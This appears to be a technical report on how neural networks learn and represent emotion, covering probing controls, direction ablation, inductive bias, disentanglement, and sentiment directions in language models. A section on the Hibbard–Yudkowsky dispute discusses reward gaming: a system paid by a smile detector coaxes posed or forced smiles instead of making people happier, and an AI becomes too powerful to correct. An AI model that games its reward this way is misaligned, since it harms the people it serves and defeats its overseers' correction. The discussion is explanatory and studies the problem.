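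Emotion labels usually apply to a whole passage, so the closest equivalent is to shuffle the labels between passages. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels in a similar way for networks trained on formal puzzles. On a puzzle with two equally common answers, probes trained on shuffled labels were within 0.2 percentage points of 50% accuracy, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect.

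Some researchers have criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that *love* can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it quite different from the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read from a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the network's representations as well as on the probe, so subtracting it from the real task's score doesn't isolate what the network has learned.

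An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights is also a useful baseline for the real task. A probe can still do fairly well on it, because different words usually produce different numbers even when the weights are random. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on a random baseline, although it was much more selective. High accuracy for fear would similarly mean little if the same probe did just as well on the untrained network.

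### Removing a direction

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Activation ablation addresses this by removing a direction from the representation and checking whether the network can still do the task. If *h* is the representation and *v* is a direction of length 1, the formula is:

new *h* = *h* − (score of *h* along *v*) × *v*

The frightened camping passage, (3, 3), has a fear score of 4.2. Subtracting 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.48, −0.36). The calm camping passage, (0, −1), has a score of −0.8, and subtracting −0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (0.48, −0.36). Because the results are identical, later layers can no longer distinguish the two passages. They can still distinguish them from the dentist passages, which both become (2.72, −2.04).

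Any damage to a network could make it less accurate, so researchers also remove random directions for comparison. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) used about 50 short passages for each of nine emotion categories to find a valence direction, then removed it at every layer of three language models. The models' accuracy at classifying movie-review sentences as positive or negative fell by 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 percentage points. The largest drop left the model at about 50%, no better than guessing. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average, although Radwan tried only three per model.

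This comparison may still be unfair, because removing different directions can change the representation by different amounts. For example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to our fear direction. The frightened camping passage scores 0.6 along it and 4.2 along the fear direction, so removing the fear direction moves the representation seven times as far. That larger change alone might explain why removing the fear direction does more damage. To make the changes equal, we would remove only one-seventh of the fear component.

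Khan and colleagues made this kind of correction in a study for a November 2026 workshop. They used labeled Reddit comments to derive directions for eight emotions in two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Together these directions span seven dimensions. The researchers removed all seven at one layer and compared the result with removing seven random dimensions. They measured the size of each change by dividing its squared length by the squared length of the original representation. Removing the emotion dimensions changed the smaller model's representations by 4.7% and the larger model's by 8.1%, while removing random dimensions changed them by 0.8% and 0.4%.

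They then removed only part of the emotion component from each text, so that the change was the same size as the one from random removal. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when classifying sentiment. The matched figures include only the loss beyond what random removal caused.

| Test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, full removal | 9.33 | 9.67 |
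| Tweets, extra loss after matching | 2.39 | 1.10 |
| Movie reviews, full removal | 1.50 | 4.17 |
| Movie reviews, extra loss after matching | 0.66 | 0.57 |

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the matched effects were statistically significant for tweets but not for movie reviews. The evidence for tweets was weaker in the larger model, where a second correction method gave a range that included zero. The full and matched tests used different samples of movie reviews, so those two rows aren't directly comparable.

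The matched test shows that, for tweets, changing the emotion directions does more harm than an equally large change in random ones. The effects were small, but judging from the average sizes of the changes, the test removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The small effects therefore don't mean that the emotion directions hardly matter, and the test doesn't show how much sentiment classification would suffer without any emotion information.

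The result also doesn't show that the effect is specific to emotion. The seven emotion dimensions contained between 41% and 67% of the direction that best separated positive from negative texts on average, while random dimensions contained about 1%. Removing the emotion dimensions may have hurt the models mainly by removing information about whether a text is positive or negative. Khan and colleagues suggest that future studies compare emotion directions with other directions taken from real data rather than with random ones.

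Even with good controls, a small drop in accuracy after removing a direction is hard to interpret, because a network may represent the same emotion in more than one direction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested this in a model that processes both images and text. Removing one emotion direction reduced emotion recognition less than removing all the dimensions spanned by six emotion vectors. Even after the larger removal, the model could still recognize emotions to some extent. The loss from removing one direction is therefore better treated as evidence that the network uses that direction than as a measure of how much it relies on the concept. Researchers can train a new probe after the removal to check whether information about the emotion remains.

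### What these tests reveal about data, objective and algorithm

Probing is most informative about the training data. The programs that produce static word vectors have much simpler architectures than Claude, and none was trained to be an assistant, but like Claude, they learned from large amounts of human writing. Their vectors are enough to recognize many emotions, so the way people use words must carry a lot of information about emotion, and learning it doesn't require a large transformer.

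Barenholtz notes that static vectors and language models differ in the amount of text, the objective, the architecture and the number of dimensions, so the gap between them can't be credited to any one of these or to the learning algorithm. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture is cleaner, because only the weights differ. If a probe does better on the trained network, the improvement comes from training, although we still don't know how much comes from the data and how much from the objective.

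Steering and ablation can show that a trained network uses the emotional information in its representations when it produces an answer, which probing alone can't show. But the training data, training objective and learning algorithm all shaped the network, so these tests don't show which of them led it to use that information. To find out, researchers have to repeat the tests on networks that were trained differently, for instance after data ablation, or before and after post-training as Anthropic did.

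## Why examples alone do not fix a concept

Suppose annotators label 1,000 photographs "happy" or "not happy" to train a network. Every photograph they label "happy" shows a smiling person, and none of the others contains anything smile-shaped. The network could fit every label by learning to detect happy people, smiling people, or any smile-shaped pattern, even one on a balloon. These are three different concepts, but they produce the same labels for all 1,000 photographs.

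Any finite set of examples fits many concepts, so a learner must prefer some of those concepts over others to classify new cases. This preference is called its inductive bias. It can't come from the examples, because they fit all the candidate concepts equally well.

### Adding polite smiles

Suppose we try to collect better examples by adding 100 photographs of people who are smiling politely, and the annotators correctly label them not happy. The people in these photographs all happen to be shop or restaurant staff in uniform, and their eyes aren't crinkled. The happy people in the original photographs all have crinkled eyes and ordinary clothes.

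| Candidate concept | Errors on the first 1,000 | Errors on all 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Is happy | 0 | 0 |
| Is smiling | 0 | 100 |
| Contains a smile-shaped pattern | 0 | 100 |
| Is smiling with crinkled eyes | 0 | 0 |
| Is smiling and not in uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Looks happy to an annotator | 0 | 0 |

The new photographs rule out two of the original three candidates, but "is happy" and three other concepts still fit. We could rule out the one about uniforms with a photograph of a delighted nurse in uniform, and the two remaining smile concepts with a photograph of a happy pianist who is too absorbed to smile.

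The concept "looks happy to an annotator" is harder to rule out because it describes how annotators chose the labels. If someone fools the annotators, the label fits this concept but not "is happy", so more labels from the same annotators would favor the wrong concept. Real emotion labels contain errors, as a later section describes.

In practice, a network might learn even the concepts with 100 errors. "Is smiling" gives the correct label for 91% of the photographs, and the network may rely on it if happiness is much harder to detect.

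### Counting the candidates

Several concepts can fit the same examples. Suppose we describe each photograph by three yes-or-no features: a smile, crinkled eyes and a uniform. This gives eight kinds of photograph. A concept can label each kind happy or not happy, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If the training photographs cover five of the eight kinds, 2³ = 8 concepts still fit.

For each kind of photograph that the network hasn't seen, four of these eight concepts give the label "happy" and four give "not happy". A learner that treated the concepts equally would have a tie every time. It could decline to answer, but then it wouldn't have learned a concept that covers new cases. So the learner needs to prefer some of these concepts over others.

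The claim that many concepts fit the same examples is also hard to reject. It is false if the examples cover every kind of input, which is possible with eight kinds but not with real photographs. *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and the number of ways to divide them into two classes is 2 raised to the power of that number.

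Yudkowsky concludes that even supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". The count shows that some bias is necessary, but it doesn't show that bias contributes more than the examples, just as the amounts of brick and mortar in Lewontin's wall don't show how much each worker contributed.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same small example illustrates a theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a learner guesses "happy" for one of the three unseen kinds of photograph and "not happy" for the other two. Of the eight concepts that still fit, the learner gets all three guesses right for one concept, two right for three, one right for three, and none right for the last. That averages 1.5 out of 3, or 50%, and any other set of guesses has the same average.

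*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that, across all problems with two possible labels, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it was not trained on. This average counts every possible labeling equally, including labelings with no pattern.

The theorem gives every possible task equal weight, so it doesn't show that learners perform equally well on the problems people care about. Nobody thinks happiness is as likely to depend on an arbitrary list of pixel patterns as on a person's circumstances. Another version of the theorem doesn't need equal weighting. It shows that every learner is likely to do badly on some task that another learner gets entirely right, but that task may be nothing like recognizing happiness.

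### Emotion axes without labels

Unlabeled examples alone don't fix a concept either. Many researchers have tried to train networks whose representations are disentangled, meaning that each number in the representation tracks one underlying factor in the data. For emotion, one number might track valence and another arousal. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabeled data alone can't guarantee a disentangled representation.

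Their theorem starts from two or more independent factors, z₁ to z_d, whose joint probability density is the product of their separate densities:

p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d)

Suppose a model generates data from a set of factors z. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. An equivalent model can therefore generate the same data from f(z), and a learner that sees only the data can't tell which set of factors is the original.

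Suppose valence *v* and arousal *a* are independent and each follows the same bell curve centered on zero. We can define two new factors:

p = (v + a)/√2  and  q = (a − v)/√2

The variables *p* and *q* are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but a change in valence changes both. They are Russell's axes rotated by 45°, with *p* running from sluggish to excited and *q* from relaxed to distressed. Unlabeled data generated this way fits both pairs of axes equally well.

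A network can still represent valence despite this. If it learned *p* and *q*, a linear probe trained with labels could recover valence exactly, because v = (p − q)/√2. Other choices of f are curved, and a linear probe might then fail even though the information is there. The theorem is about whether each factor has its own number, which most emotion probes don't require.

The proof covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. They also say that disentangled representations may be learnable in practice, because real data have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. But the bias has to match the data, and researchers can't use unlabeled data to confirm that it does.

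They then tested six training methods on seven sets of images. Each method trained a network to compress an image into ten numbers and reconstruct it, with an added penalty meant to separate the factors. For every method and image set, they tried six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each, training more than 12,000 networks in total. All the networks used the same architecture and optimizer.

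On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores within an image set. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed, which sets the starting weights, accounted for the other 41%. In this report's terms, the method and penalty are part of the objective, and the seed is part of the algorithm. The study doesn't show how much the architecture matters, because it was the same throughout.

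The researchers also looked for a reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels, but didn't find one. When they reused settings that had scored well on one image set, the resulting network beat or matched a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time on the same set with a new random seed, but only 59.3% of the time on a different set. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

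These networks learned from images without captions, so they had nothing like the emotion words that give a language model more to go on.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on happy faces

The smile example comes from a dispute about how to make very intelligent machines care about people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that machines should instead have emotions to guide their learning. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as a fixed reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

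Hibbard warned against reducing a reward to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

In a book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) quotes the central passage, in which Yudkowsky asks whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

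Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's scenario was contradictory, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person. In an email of June 5, 2006, he also objected that Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem with a primitive neural network that Hibbard had never proposed to use.

Yudkowsky illustrates why examples alone do not fix a concept with a story about a network trained to find camouflaged tanks. In the training photographs, the tanks appeared on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. It passed a test on photographs from the same collection and failed on new ones. Yudkowsky never traced the story to an original source and says it may not be true, so it serves only as an illustration.

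In his second reply, on June 12, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligent machine could tell smiley faces from human smiles. Any program can tell two images apart by checking whether their pixels differ. His concern was whether the machine would put them in different classes. If the training examples are three human smiles and a collection of dogs, cats, boats and cars, a concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits them just as well as one that doesn't. Intelligence alone doesn't determine which concept the machine will use.

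A machine could, without contradiction, detect every difference between a face and a drawing and still classify both as smiles, just as a botanist can tell two roses apart and still call both roses.

Three days later, Hibbard gave a better reply. He argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications, and that nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already given up the idea of fixed recognition by 2004, when he proposed in a paper that machines keep relearning to recognize people and their happiness, with human agreement as the reward. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008) keeps this proposal and specifies that machines should value long-term life satisfaction over short-term euphoria.

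Hibbard's revision supplies new examples as new cases arise, so it could rule out wrong concepts as polite smiles do. But it works only if people can correct the machine in time, a problem Yudkowsky had raised in his first reply, on June 6. A weak machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it about them. By the time it can make them, it may be too powerful to correct. This depends on how suddenly machines gain such abilities, which the argument about examples and concepts doesn't settle.

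Yudkowsky also claimed that a network the size of a planet would have failed on the tanks in the same way, given the same examples. This goes further than his argument supports. Many concepts fit the examples whatever the network's size, but a larger network may learn a different one. A network that has already learned from other photographs or text may also have a more suitable bias. That earlier training data would then partly explain which concept it learns.

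### Learning what happiness is and pursuing it

Whether a system can learn what happiness is and whether its training makes it pursue happiness are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse in this dispute. *Magical Categories* moves from the first to the second near its end, where Yudkowsky argues that even if a machine learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, it could earn its reward by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles.

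The gap remains even if the system has an accurate concept of happiness. Suppose a system receives one point whenever a camera detects a smile:

| Action | Person becomes happier? | Person smiles? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a good joke | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Asks the person to smile for the camera | No | Yes | 1 |
| Quietly fixes the person's heating | Yes | No | 0 |

The system may be able to predict the second column perfectly, but the reward depends only on the third. Training will therefore strengthen the request to smile as much as the joke, and won't strengthen the repair at all. Knowing that a posed smile isn't happiness might even help the system choose the easiest way to earn the point.

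The probes and steering experiments in the previous section suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has concepts of happiness and fear that go well beyond smiles. That supports Hibbard's view that intelligent machines can learn roughly what people mean by happiness, although Claude learned from far more than labeled faces. But the experiments don't show what a machine would do if its reward came from a smile detector, so they don't settle the whole dispute.

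Hibbard later worked on this question. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a page listing his writings, describes a 2012 paper that defines a machine's goals in terms of its model of the world. Such a machine would place little value on deceiving itself, because its model would predict that doing so wouldn't improve the world. For a machine meant to make people happy, though, someone would still have to specify which part of the model represents happiness, so the question of which concept it has learned would remain.

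### Which of two predictive features a network learns

When several concepts fit the examples, we can test which one a network tends to learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this with artificial images of ten shapes in ten colors and ten textures in *What shapes feature representations?* In one experiment, two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. For instance, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could identify the class from either shape or color.

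Researchers trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images in which two features each predicted the label, then used linear probes to measure how easily each feature could be read from the upper layers. In both networks, color was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The less readable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to read than before training, even though it predicted every label.

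The order was the same in untrained networks, where color was the easiest feature to read and texture the hardest. This suggests the architecture made some features more available from the start and that training built on this advantage. If smiles are easier to read than happiness from an untrained network, we might expect the network to learn smiles rather than happiness.

Another experiment tested whether a network would sacrifice accuracy to use an easier feature. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros, with an easy feature in the first half that a single layer could detect and a hard feature in the second half based on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Sarcasm can have a similar structure, because praising something good and complaining about something bad are both sincere, while praising something bad or complaining about something good often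 isn't.

Hermann and Lampinen trained small five-layer networks on 256 examples, each with an easy feature and a hard feature. They kept the hard feature matching the correct label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one did. To see which feature a network relied on, they tested it on inputs where the other feature was uninformative. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the more accurate hard feature.

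In our smile example, "is smiling" is right about 91% of the time after we add the polite smiles, so a network might well keep using it. Features that work on the training data but fail when conditions change, like this one and the weather in the tank story, are often called shortcuts.

The shortcut also affected what the networks represented. A probe could decode the easy feature from the final hidden layer even when that feature was useless, but it could decode the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. A network that relies on smiles may therefore not develop a representation of happiness that a probe could find.

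These are early results from small networks with no earlier training, and results from an artificial puzzle may not apply to emotion. The Tylenol test on Claude suggested that large language models don't always rely on the easy cue alone, but they differ from these networks in training data, objective and learning algorithm.

### What a preference for simple concepts can settle

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorem matters little in practice, because real data have structure and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. If every photograph of a smiling person has the label "happy", a short program can produce the labels from the photographs. If the labels are random, the program has to list nearly all of them.

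Almost all possible labelings are like the random one. For 1,000 photographs with two possible labels, programs at least 11 bits shorter than the plain list of labels can produce at most one in 1,024 of the possible labelings. Wolpert's average gives every labeling equal weight, so in almost all the cases it covers, there is nothing to learn.

The paper also proves a version of the theorem that shows how a classifier's possible advantage over guessing depends on its size. If the labels are random, a classifier can beat guessing only by storing information about them. With two possible labels, guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. A classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can't get the average loss on a million random labels much below 0.686.

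Real labels are more regular than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many datasets to well below the size of a plain list. They also arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. These networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, even though the tables had no visual structure.

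Language models' preference for simplicity doesn't come entirely from training data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and larger versions had a stronger preference. But untrained language models with random weights also preferred simple sequences, so some of the bias must come from the architecture and the way its weights are initialized.

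This convincingly answers the no-free-lunch theorem as an objection to machine learning in general. But examples alone still don't fix a concept, because a preference for simple patterns is itself an inductive bias. The answer also explains how one broad bias can work for many problems, so a network doesn't necessarily need a special bias for emotion.

A preference for simplicity helps much less in choosing between happiness and smiles. Both are structured concepts, and the smile is probably simpler to find in a photograph, so the preference could lead the network to the wrong answer. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems that a learner can't solve from cases where a trained model fails on an unfamiliar kind of input. The smile example belongs to the second group, since the network may do very well on more photographs like the ones it trained on.

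Preferring the simpler description doesn't determine which axes to use for emotion either. Rotating the valence and arousal axes by 45° takes only one line of arithmetic, so the rotated axes are almost as simple to describe as the originals.

However, which concept is simplest can depend on how varied the data are. In a set of posed photographs, "is smiling" is enough. In a collection of letters, jokes, arguments and farewells, a network without a concept of happiness might need separate rules for laughter, thanks, singing and good news. A single concept that connects them could be a shorter description than all those rules. This is a reason to expect broad data to favor a concept closer to happiness, provided the network is biased toward shorter descriptions.

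## What networks learn about emotion without emotion labels

Tracking people's moods can help a language model predict text, as in the earlier example of the angry customer. To see how much it might help, suppose many stories contain the line *Dana read the email twice, closed her laptop and*, and the next word is always *smiled* or *sighed*. In half of the stories the email offers her a job, and in the other half it turns her down. The following probabilities are invented:

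| | *smiled* | *sighed* |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 90% | 10% |
| Bad news | 10% | 90% |

A network that ignores Dana's mood can't do better than 50% for each word, which gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A network that tracks her mood can give 90% to the likelier word, and its average loss is:

0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

The network could get the same result by memorizing that people smile after job offers and sigh after rejections, but that could take many more connections. With 50 kinds of event and 20 kinds of reaction, linking every event directly to every reaction takes 1,000 connections, while linking each event to a mood, and the mood to each reaction, takes 70. A network with limited room for connections may therefore do better with a representation of mood.

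The benefit is small when averaged over a whole text, since Dana's mood doesn't help predict many words, such as *of* after *instead*. If one word in 50 depended on mood as much as this one does, tracking mood would lower the average loss by only about 0.007. We might expect a network to learn spelling and grammar first, and to learn about mood sooner from text where mood affects more words.

### A valence axis from word counts

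Static word vectors can recognize many emotions, as Barenholtz's experiments showed. A small table of invented counts shows how valence can emerge from nothing more than which words appear near each other:

| | *holiday* | *gift* | *funeral* | *illness* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *delighted* | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| *cheerful* | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| *gloomy* | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| *heartbroken* | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

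Every column averages 5. If we subtract 5 from each entry, *delighted* becomes (4, 2, −4, −2) and *heartbroken* becomes (−4, −2, 4, 2). A word's score along the first principal component is the sum of its first two numbers minus the sum of its last two, divided by 2. *Delighted* and *cheerful* both score 6, while *gloomy* and *heartbroken* both score −6. This one direction accounts for 90% of the variation.

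Words with opposite meanings also share many neighbors. For example, *delighted* and *heartbroken* can both follow *felt*. But if all four words appeared near *felt* equally often, subtracting the average of the *felt* column would leave only zeros, so the column wouldn't affect the result.

The example is easy because all four context words are strongly pleasant or unpleasant. Real words also differ in topic, formality and grammar, so valence may not be the largest difference between them. The counts also don't determine which end of the axis is pleasant. Researchers usually use human ratings to identify both the valence axis and its pleasant end.

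*Predicting Lexical Norms* (Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2018) tested how well word counts predict such ratings for 2,831 Dutch words. The counts came mostly from newspapers, magazines and websites. The study predicted a word's valence by averaging the human ratings of the words with the most similar patterns of neighbors. It then repeated this with word associations from more than 70,000 people, who had given the first three words that came to mind for various cues. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual ratings.

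| | From text | From word associations |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Arousal | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Dominance | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Concreteness | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.78 means that the text-based predictions accounted for about 61% of the variance in valence ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain much of the shortfall, because their reliability was 0.99. Text predicted concreteness as well as associations did, so its disadvantage doesn't extend to every property of a word. Text may carry less information about affect than people's associations do, but associations may also predict the ratings better because people use some of the same mental processes to produce both. The Dutch corpus had only 79 million words, far fewer than a current language model learns from.

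*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found that the directions in word vectors that best matched human valence ratings were highly similar across languages, especially between English and Polish. But affect isn't always prominent in a network's word representations. *Representing Affect Information in Word Embeddings* (2022) found that BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words, encoded more information about affect only after further training on emotion-related tasks or when its representations included context from emotional text.

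### The sentiment unit of 2017

The unit mentioned at the start of this report came from an attempt to learn sentiment without labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suspected that earlier unsupervised networks had done poorly on reviews because they were too small and had learned from books. So the researchers trained a large network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. In English, a byte is usually one character.

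The network was an LSTM, the older recurrent design described earlier. The values of its 4,096 units summarized the text so far. After reading each byte, the network updated this summary and used it to predict the next byte. Training took one pass through the reviews, a million weight updates and about a month on four graphics processors.

The researchers then trained a logistic regression probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was 91.8% accurate on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 11 labeled examples were enough for the probe to match an earlier supervised network that had used 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the previous best system.

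The researchers trained the probe with a penalty that favors using few units, and they noticed that the probe relied mostly on one unit. A simple threshold on this unit correctly classified 92.30% of a collection of IMDB film reviews. A probe that used all 4,096 units got 92.88%, only 0.58 percentage points more.

The unit's value changed as the network read a review, with large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous". It also changed at the ends of sentences. When the researchers held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text, the network tended to write positive reviews at 1 and negative reviews at −1. A probe could already read sentiment from the unit, and this early form of steering showed that the unit also affected the network's predictions.

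The network's advantage was mostly limited to reviews. This table compares its accuracy, in percent, with the best supervised result that Radford and colleagues listed and with skip-thought vectors, an unsupervised method trained on books:

| Test | Review network | Best supervised | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.9 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Product reviews | 91.4 | 86.3 | 83.1 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 94.6 | 95.5 | 93.7 |
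| Positive or negative opinions | 88.5 | 93.3 | 89.3 |

The product reviews in the test also came from Amazon and almost certainly overlapped with the training text. On the last test, which covers opinions outside reviews, the network was slightly worse than skip-thought vectors.

The network's accuracy also plateaued on 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. Training the probe on about 10,000 times as many labeled reviews improved its accuracy by only a little over one percentage point. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, just below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used common phrases of up to five words. The researchers thought accuracy plateaued partly because Yelp reviews cover topics like hospitality, location and atmosphere, which product reviews don't. They also suspected that a network reading one byte at a time gives too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review,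 and that a linear probe eventually stops benefiting from more labels.

In this experiment, learning to predict the next byte of these reviews was enough for the network to learn sentiment. The results also suggest that the training data mattered, because the network did best on text similar to it. But the comparison with skip-thought vectors doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since that method also uses a different architecture and learns by predicting neighboring sentences.

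The evidence about network size is weaker. Radford and colleagues tried smaller networks but compared them only on how well they predicted text, so we can't tell how large a network needs to be to learn sentiment.

The data and the objective don't fully explain why one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information, because the network could have spread that information over many units and made the same predictions. Radford and colleagues considered the question open, but suggested that the LSTM architecture may have contributed. Its gates control each unit separately, which might make the network more likely to store a property in a single unit.

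### Sentiment directions in transformers

Later work found sentiment in transformers trained on more general text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models. They wrote short film reviews by inserting 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into a template, and used five methods to find a direction that separated the two groups.

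One of the methods, k-means, sorts representations into two clusters without using labels. In GPT-2's first layer, the direction it found had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the one that logistic regression found using labels. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and random directions scored below 0.03. The difference between positive and negative adjectives was therefore large enough for k-means to find without labels.

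Unlike in the 2017 study, the direction wasn't concentrated in a few units. This fits the suggestion that the LSTM's architecture favored a single unit, but the two studies also used different training text.

A word's score along the direction also depended on context. In sentences such as *Don't doubt it*, the score for *doubt* started negative and became positive in later layers. The k-means score changed sign in 96% of 27 examples with negation.

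To test whether a Pythia model used this information, Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every layer. On reviews the model had originally classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, although those removals may also have changed the representation less.

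Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored information from the surrounding words there. In short stories about characters who liked or disliked parties, the model relied more on punctuation when more irrelevant text separated the character's preference from the question about their mood. An average of static word vectors doesn't store context at punctuation in this way.

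A single sentiment direction is probably a simplification. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction they found could split into several more specific ones, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether the representation of sentiment also depends on how a text uses it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a valence axis in each of two open-weight models, and these axes had correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 with human ratings. One model encoded valence in its early layers, whereas the other built it up gradually through its late layers. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) found this kind of structure in base models too, so post-training isn't necessary for it.

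### When emotion directions appear during pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion weights, to study anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust.

For each emotion, researchers gave the model pairs of short scenarios, one evoking that emotion and the other evoking a different one. They found the direction that accounted for most of the variation in the differences between the paired scenarios, then used it to steer the model. ChatGPT rated how strongly the resulting text expressed the emotion.

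Steering toward anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect began to rise sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and steering toward them remained less effective. The model could write angry text when asked before steering could make it do so, so it had learned something about anger before steering began to work.

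The dates are approximate for other reasons too. The researchers briefly trained each checkpoint on dialogues before testing it, because the raw checkpoints weren't trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT's ratings are subjective, and the researchers used the same steering strength throughout, which may not suit every emotion equally well.

A model may also represent something before its output shows it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an early checkpoint of Pythia the words *The keys to the cabinet*. The checkpoint scored *is* higher than *are* as the next word. But when they applied the finished model's output weights to the same representation, *are* scored higher. The early checkpoint had already encoded that the subject was plural, but its output weights hadn't yet learned to use this.

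He and colleagues tested grammar, names and numbers rather than emotion. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output weights learned. When these weights learned faster, the models' answers began to reflect their internal information sooner, with little effect on the final loss. When a model seems to acquire an ability can therefore depend on a detail of the learning algorithm.

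A later checkpoint has learned from more text and has also had more weight updates. Either could explain why an emotion becomes steerable, so comparing checkpoints alone can't separate their effects.

### Predicting beauty ratings from image networks

Networks can also learn information related to affect without any text. In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the average beauty ratings of 900 images from OASIS, a collection that covers a wide range of valence and arousal. Between 100 and 110 people had rated each image.

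The researchers ran the images through networks that had never learned from beauty ratings. They then trained a linear regression on each layer's representations and tested it on images it hadn't seen. Their score compares the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, *r*, with the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation the reliability of the ratings allows:

explainable variance explained = *r*² / (noise ceiling)²

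The noise ceiling was 0.988, so differences between raters had little effect on the average ratings. Eighteen networks trained only on images, with the contrastive method described earlier, explained an average of 60.7% of the explainable variance. The best image-only network, trained on about a billion images, explained 74.6%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

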